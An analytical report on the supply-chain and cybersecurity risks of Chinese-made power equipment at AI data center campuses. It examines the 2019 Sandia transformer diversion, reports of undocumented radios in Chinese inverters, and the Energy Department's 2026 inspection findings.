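# Chinese-made transformers, inverters and generators at AI data centers: how large the security risk is

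## How electricity reaches an AI campus and which equipment contains computers

An AI campus is a site of one or more data centers that train or run AI models, plus its substations and any on-site power generation. The largest campuses draw hundreds of megawatts, and all of it passes through transformers, switches, batteries and converters before it reaches a server. Chinese companies dominate the world market for battery cells and for inverters, which turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into alternating current. They also sell transformers and gas generators.

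The US government's concern about Chinese-made power equipment became visible in 2019, when a Chinese transformer went to Sandia National Laboratories, a federal weapons laboratory. Reports of unexplained radios in Chinese inverters came later. On August 26, 2026, the White House issued an executive order (the August 2026 order) on foreign-produced equipment for the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage grid and the generation that keeps it stable. Public discussion tends to mix three worries: hidden hardware, a manufacturer's ordinary ability to reach its products over the internet, and dependence on a rival for supply. Each worry has different evidence behind it and applies to different machines.

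### The argument about control layers

*Electrotech Moneyball* (Benich, Stewart and Krejsa, May 2026) argues that the serious security risk is concentrated in "digitally active control layers", meaning the firmware, management electronics and cloud software that control how equipment behaves. Commodity hardware underneath, such as battery cells, carries much less risk, according to the paper, which comes from the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute. At the launch event, FDD's *The Electrotech Stack at Risk* (2026), Emma Stewart explained that to carry out a cyberattack on a device, "you need to be able to actually talk to it", which is impossible with the electrolyte in a battery.

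The three derive a ranking with three tiers from this. Control layers belong in the first, under tight domestic control. Trusted allies can supply the second, and buyers can source the third worldwide, with some testing and disclosure. Parts of a single product can fall in different tiers. A battery's management system belongs in the first and its cells roughly in the third, so a trusted controller could act as a "firebreak" above Chinese cells. Besides security, the ranking depends on how urgently the country needs the technology and how much industrial advantage comes with making it.

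Benich and Krejsa both worked in the White House cyber office, and Stewart leads a center at Idaho National Laboratory that studies the security of digital energy equipment. They want more scrutiny of Chinese controllers but warn that blanket bans would stall construction. Their worked examples are batteries and solar panels. Applying their argument to an AI campus means extending it to transformers and generators, which takes some care because a part that no hacker can reach may still be the hardest to replace.

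### From the transmission line to the racks

Sites that need more than 100 megawatts should connect directly to the transmission grid, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). The transmission line ends at a substation, where circuit breakers can cut the current. Protective relays measure voltage and current and control when the breakers open. The breaker is a mechanical switch, but a modern relay is a small computer that normally sends data to the utility's control center.

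The power next reaches the large power transformer, a custom-built machine that often weighs hundreds of tons and links the high-voltage line to the site. More substation transformers lower the voltage for distribution across the campus, commonly to between 12 and 35 kilovolts. Switchgear, a row of cabinets holding breakers, relays and meters, divides the power among feeders. Each feeder runs to a distribution transformer, a smaller unit near the server halls that lowers the voltage again, often to 480 volts.

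From there a switchboard passes the power to the UPS (uninterruptible power supply), a set of batteries and electronics that smooths the supply and keeps the servers running during an interruption. If the interruption lasts, standby generators start and an automatic transfer switch moves the load to them. In conventional data centers, the UPS has to power the servers for only a few seconds before the generators take over. Power distribution units split the power from the UPS among the racks.

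*Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a generic design for planners, built from identical 2.5-megawatt blocks. A site with 500 megawatts of computing needs 200 blocks. The unit counts in the table come from this paper. It does not cover controllers or outside connections, so those two columns describe common practice, which varies from site to site.

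| Equipment | Units at 500 MW | What has a controller | Usual outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer (250 MVA) | 4 | Tap changer, cooling and monitor; the core and windings are passive | Utility or campus control network; sometimes the maker's monitoring service |
| Substation transformer (50 MVA) | 20 | The same parts, often simpler | The same, less often |
| Voltage-support converter (STATCOM) | 1 | The whole device | Utility control center; sometimes a maker's support link |
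| Switchgear | Varies | Relays and meters; the breakers are mechanical | Campus control system |
| Distribution transformer | 200 | Often nothing beyond a temperature sensor | Usually none |
| Standby generator set | 200 | Engine controls and voltage regulator | Building management system; often a maker's or dealer's monitoring service |
| Transfer switch | 200 | Switching logic | Building management system |
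| UPS module | 800 | The whole device | Building management system; often the maker's service |
| Power distribution unit | 2,400 | Meters and, in some models, remote switching | Data center management network |

(MVA, megavolt-amperes, is the unit of transformer capacity and is close to megawatts for most purposes.)

Three of the four largest transformers can carry the whole site, and the fourth is a spare in case one breaks. A spare does not protect against a common-cause failure, in which several units fail for the same reason, such as faulty firmware in every controller. The 800 UPS modules are a concern here because operators tend to buy them in bulk from one maker, and every module runs on software.

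The amount of software in the chain is also growing. Utilities are replacing hardwired substations with digital ones that communicate with their central control systems, according to *Digital Substation Cybersecurity*, from the equipment maker ABB. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a move inside the data center from central UPS systems to batteries in each rack, and then to solid-state transformers, which change voltage with fast electronic switches. A conventional distribution transformer contains almost nothing that can be programmed, while a solid-state one would be computer-controlled throughout. Buyers who ignored where the old ones were made would have reason to ask about the new ones.

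### What a transformer can and cannot be told to do

The working part of a conventional transformer is a steel core with two or more copper windings around it. Alternating current in one winding produces a changing magnetic field in the core, and that field induces a voltage in the other. The number of turns in each winding fixes the result:

output voltage ÷ input voltage = output turns ÷ input turns

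A transformer with a tenth as many turns of wire on its output side as on its input side lowers 345 kilovolts to 34.5. This process uses no stored instructions or signals, so no message can alter it. A May 2020 news article, which Alrich (2020) quotes on his grid-security blog, concluded that transformers are passive devices without software that a foreign attacker could reach.

A transformer's core and windings contain no computers, but much of the equipment around them now does. A load tap changer is a motor-driven switch that connects the circuit at different points along a winding. It adds or removes a few turns to hold the output voltage steady as demand shifts, typically within a range of about ten percent either way. Someone who controls the switch can move the voltage only within that range. Another controller starts fans and oil pumps when the temperature rises. If cooling stops,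 a heavily loaded transformer will overheat unless its load is reduced, though separate protection should disconnect it first.

Then there are the monitors, which track temperature, gases dissolved in the oil and the condition of the insulated terminals. Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Securing the Modern Grid*, list three current product lines, ETOS, Sensformer and TXpert, none of them from a Chinese company. They report that researchers have found unencrypted communication and weak authentication in monitors of this kind. (Stewart's center at Idaho published their study, so its agreement with the Carnegie Mellon paper is not independent confirmation.)

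How much an intruder could do through a monitor depends heavily on how the owner sets it up. *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7* (Conway, Lee and Shearer, 2020), an analysis for the security training organization SANS, describes several setups. Some monitors can run the cooling fans if the utility wants them to. Some owners connect monitors to the substation's control network, where a compromised monitor might reach other devices. Others connect them to an office network for maintenance reports, with no way to affect the transformer. A manufacturer planning to exploit a monitor would have to know in advance which setup the customer would choose.

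In December 2020, the US Department of Energy restricted Chinese equipment serving certain military sites. The order covered large transformers as well as their tap changers, cooling systems and pressure relays (Morgan Lewis, *DOE Prohibits All Chinese Equipment in Electric Infrastructure Serving Certain Defense Facilities*, 2020). The department revoked it four months later.

Even a transformer that contains no computer can be sabotaged. Alrich points out that someone could physically rig it to malfunction or even blow up later. A buyer would look for this with factory inspections and electrical tests, since network security would not find it.

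### Generation behind the meter

Many campuses now add their own power behind the meter, on the customer's side of the utility connection, mainly to avoid waiting for the grid. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the work on the grid side takes five to ten years. Some grid operators also require data centers to add generation. Since December 2025, Ireland's has required those of 10 MVA or more to provide it on the site or nearby. Benich and colleagues cite an estimate that on-site and co-located generation will meet 25 to 33 percent of new data center demand through 2030, usually with gas generation and batteries together.

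A generator set is an engine or gas turbine packaged with a generator and its controls. The engine block, shaft and generator windings are passive, like a transformer core. The controls regulate fuel, speed and voltage, match the machine to the grid or to other generators before it connects, and shut it down when a sensor detects a problem. Makers and dealers commonly offer remote monitoring, because finding a fault early saves a repair visit. The owner of standby units that run a few hours a year loses little by disconnecting that service. A campus that runs on its generators every day relies more on the maker's diagnostics, and it has more to lose if the controls don't work properly.

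Battery storage systems contain more software than any other equipment in the yard. Each has management electronics that supervise the cells' charging and safety, inverters that exchange power with the campus, and a site controller that sets when the batteries charge and discharge. Many connect to a cloud platform. Older inverters switched off when the grid was disturbed, but current models regulate voltage and help stabilize frequency, so bad instructions to a large one could do real harm. Benich and colleagues complain that public concern has focused on small household inverters, while the large central ones, which matter far more to the grid, get less attention. Most inverters on an AI campus are of the larger kind.

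### Four different risks

An implant is hardware or software that someone deliberately puts into equipment, in this case before delivery, to give an outsider hidden access or control. An undocumented component is a part, such as a cellular radio, that is missing from the device's paperwork, and it may have an innocent explanation. Conway and colleagues accept that a pre-delivery implant is possible but doubt that an attacker would choose one. They argue that attackers make mistakes and need continuing access to fix them, and that discovery would wreck the exporting country's trade. They also note that the implant needs a trigger. A timer might go off at a useless moment, and an implant that contacts the attacker over the network is about as easy to detect as an ordinary intrusion. The point about detection is weaker for an implant with its own cellular radio, which would bypass the site's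 network, and Conway and colleagues do advise utilities to check their most important sites for unknown wireless signals.

Vendor remote access is the declared connection through which a manufacturer monitors, updates or controls its equipment, and most customers want it. Benich and colleagues note that it also gives the manufacturer the technical means to watch how a site operates, change its settings or disable the equipment. A company with such a connection, or a government that can give that company orders, has little need for a hidden implant. The risk lasts as long as the connection does, so inspecting the equipment on delivery cannot rule it out.

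Any attacker can exploit ordinary software flaws, so the maker's nationality matters less. Culler and colleagues describe fixed passwords, insecure cloud interfaces and unencrypted traffic in solar equipment from many suppliers. In November 2025, they wrote that the worst scenarios were largely theoretical and that most of the evidence came from laboratories. The next month, Russian state hackers attacked control equipment at more than thirty energy sites in Poland. Benich and colleagues call this the first documented attack on distributed energy equipment at such a scale.

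A supplier can withhold equipment or spare parts without using any computer, and this affects passive equipment most. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) projects that under high growth the United States will be short of about 28.5 percent of the transformers, inverters, UPS systems and similar equipment it needs by 2030. Copper is the first constraint in the paper's model, even without a Chinese embargo, and trade disruption makes the shortage worse. Benich and colleagues consider a cutoff a slow problem because installed equipment keeps working. That is surely correct for a new campus, but an existing campus that has just lost a transformer and has no spare would be affected immediately.

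### What "Chinese-made" can mean

The label "Chinese-made" covers three situations. In the simplest, a Chinese-owned company makes the product, and all four risks can apply. The company controls production, writes the firmware and often keeps the service connection. Moving its assembly line to another country shortens the supply route but doesn't take away any of that control or access.

Equipment that a Western company makes at its own factory in China carries much less vendor-access risk, because the parent company abroad normally controls the firmware and remote access. This holds only if the Chinese subsidiary has no control over the software keys and update servers. Someone could still tamper with the equipment on the production line, and Beijing could still block exports.

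The third case, a Western product with Chinese parts, is very common. Nearly all the power conversion systems that California has approved include some Chinese-made part, according to a supply chain analysis that Culler and colleagues cite. The risk depends on the part. A Chinese steel bracket raises only a supply concern, while a communications module could hold an implant or an unpatched flaw. White-labeled products, which one company makes and another sells under its own brand, belong with the first case whatever the brand, because the original maker may still write the firmware and run the servers.

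### China's National Intelligence Law

Much of the argument about Chinese owners is based on a 2017 law that requires Chinese organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate" with national intelligence work. Benich and colleagues interpret it to mean that manufacturers cannot refuse an order to modify firmware or keep access open.

Chinese officials deny this. Premier Li Keqiang said in March 2019 that China did not ask its companies to spy on other countries and would not do so in future. The telecommunications company Huawei submitted a legal opinion to US regulators in 2018 arguing that the law gives the state no power to make manufacturers plant backdoors, and the statute does require intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights of organizations. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, and other critics of the opinion replied that the wording hardly matters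 because no court would protect a company that refused. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about what Beijing could do, but that isn't evidence that Beijing has done it. No public case shows China using the law to tamper with power equipment abroad.

Under a narrower and less ambiguous Chinese rule from 2021, vendors must report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to Culler and colleagues. This can be well before a fix exists. The Chinese state may therefore know about a weakness in an inverter or battery controller when the campus that depends on it does not.

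## The Chinese transformer sent to Sandia in 2019

The best-known claim of an implant in Chinese power equipment concerns a large power transformer. A US government agency ordered it in 2017 for a substation in Colorado, but when it reached Texas in 2019, it went to Sandia National Laboratories instead. Neither Sandia nor the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, appears to have published any findings. Outsiders have argued about the case ever since, relying mostly on a few news reports and one remark by a former official.

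### The order, the diversion and the disclosure

The buyer, the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), is an Energy Department agency that sells power from federal dams to local utilities in the West. Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*, which has the fullest chronology, reports that WAPA ordered the transformer on September 26, 2017, from Jiangsu Huapeng Transformer, a privately held company in Changzhou. The transformer weighed about 500,000 pounds, cost nearly $3 million, and was meant for WAPA's Ault substation, which sends electricity toward Denver. In Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks* (2021), Joe Weiss, a consultant on control-system security, gives the winning bid as $2,478,000 and cites a colleague's estimate that such a unit would normally cost at least $3.2 million.

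Jiangsu Huapeng shipped the transformer from Shanghai to Houston in August 2019. Jim Cai, the company's North American representative, told Vice that it had planned to carry the transformer to Ault on a special railcar and install it there. Before the ship docked, WAPA cancelled the delivery and installation and said it didn't want a warranty, which buyers of such expensive equipment almost always take. WAPA itself then moved the transformer to Sandia, in Albuquerque. On September 25, it gave a Texas contractor a $6.1 million no-bid contract for a replacement transformer for Ault and two other large pieces of equipment. The contract record lists Croatia as the place of work.

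WAPA changed its plans while the transformer was still at sea, so nothing American inspectors found after it landed can have caused the diversion. That rules out one common version of the story. WAPA also ordered the replacement so quickly that it can't have expected Sandia to return the transformer soon.

Rebecca Smith of the Wall Street Journal made all this public on May 27, 2020. President Trump had signed an executive order on foreign grid equipment on May 1, and utilities were still trying to work out why. According to Alrich, who quotes her report, some of Smith's sources thought officials suspected the transformer's electronics of having hidden malicious capabilities, but said they didn't know whether anyone had found any. According to *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* (Behr and Vasquez, 2020), the Journal identified the suspect part as a monitor that checks the insulating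 oil for deterioration.

### Seizure or transfer

The Journal's headline called the event a seizure. Other sources told Behr and Vasquez that this was the wrong word, because the transformer was on its way to one part of the Energy Department and went to another instead. The sources said department headquarters wanted the equipment tested, and Sandia tested it.

Cai objected to the word too. WAPA had paid in full, he said, and "how WAPA uses this unit is not our business." Haddad's *Chinese transformer siezed by US government under possible security concerns* (2020) reports that he had not known where the transformer was until the Journal asked him for comment. A week after the Journal's story, an unnamed employee in the manufacturer's media office told the state-run Global Times that American officials could not have commandeered a product the company had already handed over to its customer.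 Global Times' *Chinese transformer provider clarifies foreign media report* (2020) also quoted an industry analyst, Xiang Ligang, who called China an easy target for Washington and said an investigation needed "actual evidence instead of groundless allegations."

The manufacturer and the anonymous American sources agree on the legal point, and they are almost certainly right. The difference matters because "seizure" suggests that officials had evidence against the seller, while an owner needs no such evidence to test its own property.

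The Energy Department did not explain its actions. WAPA's chief executive, Mark Gabriel, repeatedly told Vice that what happened to the transformer was "critical electric infrastructure information", a category that the department may withhold from the public. Environmental and consumer groups were already in court arguing that the department's rules for that category were too broad.

### Jiangsu Huapeng's American customers

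Jiangsu Huapeng was an established supplier by then. Its marketing materials say it delivered a 345-kilovolt transformer to an Oklahoma utility in 2010, and two years later it claimed that its equipment supported a tenth of New York City's load. By 2020 it reported more than 100 deliveries in the United States and Canada. Its customers included the New York Power Authority, B.C. Hydro, MidAmerican Energy and EDF Renewables, according to Transformer Technology's *U.S. seized a power transformer shipped from China*. The largest unit, rated at 610 megavolt-amperes (MVA), connects a power plant in Bayonne, New Jersey, to New York's grid. Cai said that none of the more than 7,000 high-voltage units the company had sold worldwide had ever been involved in a cybersecurity incident. That record is reassuring about ordinary faults, but it doesn't rule out an implant meant for wartime, which would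 cause no incident until someone used it.

Charles Durant, then the Energy Department's deputy director of counterintelligence, told E&E News in April 2019 that over 200 Chinese transformers had entered the US energy sector in ten years, and that before then "there were zero." Federal import records support his count. Michael Mabee, a retired Army sergeant major who campaigns on grid security, tabulates them in *Comments and Recommendations of Michael Mabee on Energy Sector Supply Chain Review* (2021). His yearly figures for units above 100 MVA add up to 211 from 2009 through 2018, with four more in 2008. The main transformers of a large AI campus are in the same size class.

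Mabee also argues that Jiangsu Huapeng's American sales partner, Doubletree Systems, has ties to the Chinese government. He cites brochures on Doubletree's website that call the firm a company of XJ Group, which belongs to the state-owned State Grid Corporation of China. If he is right, a state company was involved in sales and warranty service, but a sales connection does not by itself give anyone remote access to a transformer.

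### Who made the electronics

A software backdoor has to be in the electronics attached to the transformer, and most of those reportedly were not Chinese. Cai said American and British suppliers, which WAPA had chosen, made a number of the parts. Duane Highley, a utility chief executive who helped lead the industry's security council, told Behr and Vasquez that US companies had made most of the digital controls and that these came with the unit, as is common.

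This makes the simplest theory, that the manufacturer wrote malicious firmware for its own product, much less likely. Jiangsu Huapeng would not normally have written the software in an American company's monitor or held the keys to update it. Kevin Perry, a former grid-security auditor whom Alrich consulted, said the monitor he had seen most often on transformers of all brands came from General Electric.

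But the controls could still have been tampered with, even though their suppliers weren't Chinese. If they arrived with the transformer, they had probably been in a Chinese factory, where someone could have altered them or wired in an extra device. The word "most" also means that some of the electronics could have been Chinese. Altering the American and British devices would have been more deliberate than shipping bad firmware and easier to detect, because their makers could compare them with their own designs. An AI campus that buys a Chinese transformer can get the same protection by choosing the monitor and tap-changer controls itself and having them fitted after delivery.

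### The "hardware backdoor" claim

Weiss made the accusation on May 11, 2020, more than two weeks before the Journal's report. In Control Global's *Emergency Executive Order 13920*, he wrote that a utility had received a Chinese transformer and that acceptance tests at its site had found "electronics that should NOT have been part of the transformer – hardware backdoors." He added that the transformer was now at a government installation. He claimed that China could use the backdoors to cause an "Aurora" event whenever it chose. Aurora was a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory that wrecked a generator by connecting it to the grid out of step. Weiss named no source and did not describe the electronics.

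Conway and colleagues gave the claim a credibility score of 0, which on their scale means "cannot be determined". Some readers misread this as a finding that the claim was false, but even "improbable" is a separate score of 1. They also gave the claim 0 for technical detail, and found no link between the executive order and any backdoor.

Alrich went further and argued, with two sound objections, that the claim made no sense. Alrich pointed out in *Joe Weiss solves the mystery!* (2020) that the transformer had gone straight from the port to Sandia, so no utility could have tested it on delivery. Alrich also called the reasoning circular in *The Chinese transformer didn't have a backdoor* (2020), since Weiss used the executive order as proof of a backdoor and the backdoor as proof that the order was justified.

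Alrich's technical objections are weaker. He first argued that a backdoor would have nothing to act on, because no processor controls a transformer. After a reader from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, reminded him of tap changers, he conceded that a compromised one could affect the grid, though probably only if several substations were compromised at once. Weiss later made tap changers his main example. In Control Global's *The Chinese hardware backdoors can cause transformer failures* (2020), he described a firmware failure in a tap changer's controls that caused a transformer to fail at a nuclear plant. That was an accident, but it means that a bad controller can damage the transformer as well as shift its voltage. Alrich's objection about Aurora is stronger, because Aurora damages rotating machines. A transformer could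 at most serve as a route to the relays that protect a generator, and Conway and colleagues knew of no public study of such an attack.

Alrich also argued from how governments behave. If Sandia had found something dangerous, he said, officials would have warned utilities that owned similar transformers, at least in classified briefings, and neither he nor Perry had heard of any such warning. The department had also told utilities that the executive order required nothing new of them yet. This is evidence, but it would be stronger if the government shared what it knew more readily. Highley said officials had literally answered "Google it" when utilities asked them for threat intelligence.

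The other argument was that China would gain nothing from an attack, because the United States would immediately trace it to China and treat it as an act of war. This is convincing for peacetime but has little bearing on a conflict over Taiwan. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told Behr and Vasquez that Chinese defense writers discuss attacks on infrastructure as a way to deter American involvement in such a conflict.

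Weiss's account changed over the following year. By February 2021, in Control Global's *Information sharing on control system cyber incidents isn't working* (2021), he was describing two transformers. He wrote that a utility had found extra electronics in the first, so the Energy Department intercepted the next one and sent it to Sandia. This version removes Alrich's objection about delivery, but it contradicts the original post, in which the transformer with the backdoor was the one at the government site. Weiss now wrote that he had "surmised" what worried officials about the Sandia unit, and he treated its contents as an open question. Yet in Control Global's *Do the Chinese "own" our electric grids and other infrastructures?*, he again stated as fact that backdoors had been found in the transformer "installed" at Ault in August 2019, although it was never installed there.

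The columnist Llewellyn King had published a similar two-transformer story in July 2020, in *Are Manchurian Candidates Lurking in the Electric System?* (King, 2020). He wrote that the first transformer belonged to a large investor-owned utility and contained counterfeit parts and, "perhaps", backdoors. King mentions sources of his own, but the column draws heavily on Weiss, so it is weak corroboration. No utility has come forward as the owner of the first transformer.

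### Latham Saddler's statement

The strongest evidence that Sandia found something is a remark by Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council under Trump. In an interview on July 16, 2021, Saddler said the laboratory "found hardware" in the transformer that gave "somebody in China" the ability to switch it off. Mabee quoted him in a complaint to federal energy regulators the following month (*Chinese Transformer Complaint Filed with U.S. Government*, 2021).

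Saddler is a far better witness than Weiss, because he held a post in which he could have seen a classified report and his statement concerns this transformer. But in the passage that Mabee quotes, he does not say what the hardware was or how he knew about it. A transformer has no off switch, but his remark could still make technical sense, because a device that sent false readings might cause operators or protective equipment to disconnect a healthy transformer. Andrew Ginter, an industrial security executive, described interruptions of that general kind to Behr and Vasquez, and stressed that there were no public reports of such attacks or of malicious parts in transformers.

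Later publications made the remark look better supported than it was. Mabee (2021), in *Chinese Transformer Threat Now Confirmed by Two Administrations*, counted a US intelligence estimate from October 2021 as a second confirmation, and Industrial Cyber's *Chinese transformers in critical electric sector confirmed by two US administrations* repeated this. The passage both quote from the estimate says only that China's lead in high-voltage equipment "creates cyber vulnerability risks." It is a general judgment about a market and does not mention Sandia.

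### Why the department took it and what it probably found

There is much better evidence about why the Energy Department diverted the transformer than about what Sandia found in it.

The department probably wanted to study a Chinese transformer, whatever it contained. E&E News' *China and America's 400-ton electric albatross* reported in April 2019 that no one had yet found a booby-trapped part in any Chinese equipment, but Durant and other officials were already worried about Chinese transformers. People familiar with the case told Behr and Vasquez that the head of the department's electricity office was suspicious of Jiangsu Huapeng's products in particular. The department already owned one of those products, which was about to arrive. According to Weiss, WAPA's specification had not required anyone to watch it being built at the factory, which is a common precaution with transformers of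 this size. Taking it apart would have been the obvious way to find out what it contained.

There is less evidence for other theories about the motive. Cai suspected that officials blamed his company's Bayonne transformer for an electrical fault that turned New York's sky blue in December 2018. The utility, ConEd, traced the fault to voltage-monitoring equipment in its own substation, and engineers told Vice that a transformer in Bayonne was very unlikely to have caused it. Cai also wondered whether Sandia wanted the machine for its research on hybrid transformers, but the transformer was custom-built for Ault. Some outsiders thought the government meant to copy the design for American manufacturers, but security specialists said the United States does not spy for private companies in this way.

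If Sandia found a remote off switch, the government's later behavior is hard to understand. More than 100 transformers from the same company were in service in North America, and no public warning or recall followed. Imports of Chinese transformers above 100 MVA rose from 25 in 2019 to 54 in 2020, although utilities had probably ordered many of those before the diversion. The department's December 2020 order covered only certain military sites, and the new administration, which could have read Sandia's results, revoked it. Secrecy could explain the lack of a public warning, but not why utilities could keep buying Chinese transformers.

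A clean result would fit that behavior better. But the silence is poor evidence of a clean result, because officials who had spent millions of dollars on a suspicion had little reason to announce that it was wrong. Most likely, the department diverted the transformer out of a general suspicion, and Sandia found nothing it considered an urgent danger to the others. Sandia may still have found an undocumented component, which Saddler or whoever briefed him took for a switch.

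### What an inspection could reveal

A laboratory with a whole transformer and no deadline can examine it far more thoroughly than a utility's acceptance test does. Inspectors can compare every part with the drawings, trace each wire and listen for radio signals. They can also drain the oil and open the tank, where explosives or a deliberately weakened winding would be visible. An extra circuit board or a cellular radio would be hard to miss. Inspectors can also copy the firmware from the monitor and the tap-changer controls and compare it with a clean version from the maker. The makers of these parts were American and British, so Sandia could have asked them for one.

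Changes inside a chip are much harder to find, because the chip may look and behave normally until a particular signal arrives. A security flaw planted in firmware can look exactly like a programmer's mistake. Conway and colleagues suggest that even an obvious extra part could come from criminals who sell cheap counterfeits, with no government involved.

Sandia also could not observe the transformer as WAPA would have used it at Ault, connected to WAPA's own network. WAPA had chosen many of the electronics itself, so a Jiangsu Huapeng transformer in New York or Nevada might have had quite different ones. Finding or ruling out an implant in WAPA's monitor would therefore not have shown whether those other transformers contained one.

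## Reports of undocumented radios in inverters and what inspectors found

The Sandia case concerned a single transformer. In May 2025, Reuters published a much broader claim that American experts had found unexplained communication devices in Chinese inverters and batteries. Such devices matter more in inverters than in transformers, because inverters run entirely on software. Eight months later, the Energy Department told the power industry that its laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters and found no clear evidence of anything malicious.

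### The Reuters report of May 14, 2025

The story relied on two people, whom Reuters did not name because they had no permission to speak to the press. According to the full text, republished by the South African news site TechCentral, both said that US experts who take apart grid equipment to check for security problems had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. Only one source said that the experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries from multiple Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

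The report of cellular radios therefore concerns batteries and comes from one source. Reuters did not specify what kind of devices the experts had found in inverters. The sources would not name any manufacturer or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not find out how many inverters and batteries they had examined. It also did not report whether the devices were switched on, had ever contacted anyone, or were connected to the equipment's controls.

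Those missing details matter because a radio can't be used to switch anything off unless it has power, an antenna, an account with a mobile carrier and a link to the circuits that control the current. Utilities usually install firewalls that stop inverters from communicating directly with China. A cellular radio could get around the firewall through the mobile phone network, and one source called this "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid." But an active radio would leave records with the carrier, which in the United States would normally be an American company.

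The Energy Department neither confirmed nor denied the discoveries. Its spokesman said there were "significant challenges" in getting manufacturers to disclose and document what their products can do, and that such functions "may not have malicious intent." The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements." Huawei, the world's largest inverter maker, declined to comment. The story named no brand or model, so no manufacturer could check the claim against its own designs.

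The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. The trade publication pv magazine, in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025), said it could not verify the information. Some of the most alarmed reactions came from competitors. The European Solar Manufacturing Council called the report "very concerning", and an executive at the Israeli inverter maker SolarEdge warned in the Reuters article of catastrophic effects on the grid. They may be right about the danger, but they would also gain from restrictions on Chinese products.

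Schneier's criticism is fair, but the basic claim is still believable. People who work on government inspections can rarely speak on the record, and the department's reply looks like a partial confirmation. A spokesman who knew of no undocumented functions would have had little reason to discuss whether they were malicious. However, the story lacked evidence for the word "rogue", which suggests that someone hid the devices on purpose.

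### The Danish circuit boards

A week later, on May 21, the energy trade association Green Power Denmark reported what seemed to be a second discovery, of unexplained electronic components in imported circuit boards intended for energy supply equipment. Its technical director, Jørgen Christensen, told Reuters that he did not know how critical this was or "whether there are bad intentions behind it."

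The find came from a routine inspection. Christensen would not identify the components, the country they came from or the part of the energy system the boards were meant for. DK Havenergi reported that he said they might be harmless, because manufacturers design some electronics for several purposes. The association said work with the supplier had stopped for the time being and the authorities knew about the case.

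In June, Green Power Denmark ruled out a link with the American reports. pv magazine reported that the boards were not for solar inverters and that the investigation concerned other energy supply technology. Christensen still did not know whether anyone had acted maliciously, but he maintained that the components "should not be there."

The Danish case therefore doesn't support the Reuters story. Without a country of origin, it isn't even evidence about Chinese equipment. It does show that a careful buyer can open a product and find parts that nobody can immediately explain.

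### Federal warnings based on earlier reports

Two US transportation agencies later issued warnings that appear to confirm the Reuters story. Neither adds much.

The Federal Highway Administration issued a four-page advisory on August 20, 2025, about solar-powered equipment such as road signs, traffic cameras and weather stations. According to Reuters' *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025), the advisory warned of undocumented cellular radios "in certain foreign-manufactured power inverters and BMS" (battery management systems). This went further than the May story, which had mentioned cellular radios only in batteries. The agency cited federal and state reporting, so it may have known of another find. But the Department of Transportation told Reuters that the advisory "summarises public and unclassified reporting", which probably included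 the May story. The department referred further questions to the federal cybersecurity agency, which had just referred Reuters to the department.

The second warning went to railroads on January 29, 2026. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) repeated the Reuters claim and described it as "corroborated by a U.S. Department of Energy report". The alert cited Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024), which came out six months before the Reuters story. That report examines supply chains and what could go wrong if battery equipment misbehaved. It notes that most installations poorly document the connections through which battery makers monitor their products, and it warns that someone could tamper with power conversion equipment in the factory or during shipping. Both points make the Reuters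 claim more plausible, but neither is a report that anyone found a radio.

The Idaho study offers a possible innocent explanation for radios in batteries. Makers collect data from batteries in service to detect early signs of failure and fire, which requires the battery system to communicate outside the utility's or integrator's firewall. Large American vendors such as Tesla and Fluence do the same, though they separate monitoring from control. A cellular radio is a convenient way to send this data from a remote site. If the maker forgot to list the radio, or the company that assembled the system didn't pass the information on, an inspector would find what the source described to Reuters. The buyer would still be unable to secure the connection, because it wouldn't know the connection existed.

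### The Energy Department's inspection

The Energy Department had already looked into the claim about inverters by the time the railroad alert appeared. Its analysis, dated January 20, 2026, went to companies in the energy industry but not to the public. Nichola Groom of Reuters, who saw a copy, reported on February 10 its main conclusion that there was "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined".

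pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* gives more detail. The department's national laboratories inspected "approximately 30 inverters". In two of them, the communications that inspectors observed differed from the official documentation. The department judged both differences "non-malicious" and "non-intentional". Neither news account describes the differences or lists the makers and models in the sample.

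The department also explained why an honest manufacturer's paperwork might leave out a radio. "As built" documents, which describe equipment as delivered, often list only the active communication features. A manufacturer may use the same circuit board in products with and without wireless service, and disable the radio where the customer hasn't ordered it. The Idaho study describes the same practice across solar and battery equipment, where nearly identical hardware can have different functions enabled. An inspector may therefore find a radio in an inverter whose documents correctly list no active wireless connection.

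This explanation fits both the Reuters story and the two discrepancies, and it is the most likely for most of the inverter finds. But software may be able to turn on an inactive radio, so the department told owners to check for themselves which communication functions their inverters have and to disable those they do not need. It added that manufacturers may keep access for warranty or safety reasons, often under contracts that allow it only "as required". An owner who signs such a contract may not know when the manufacturer is connected.

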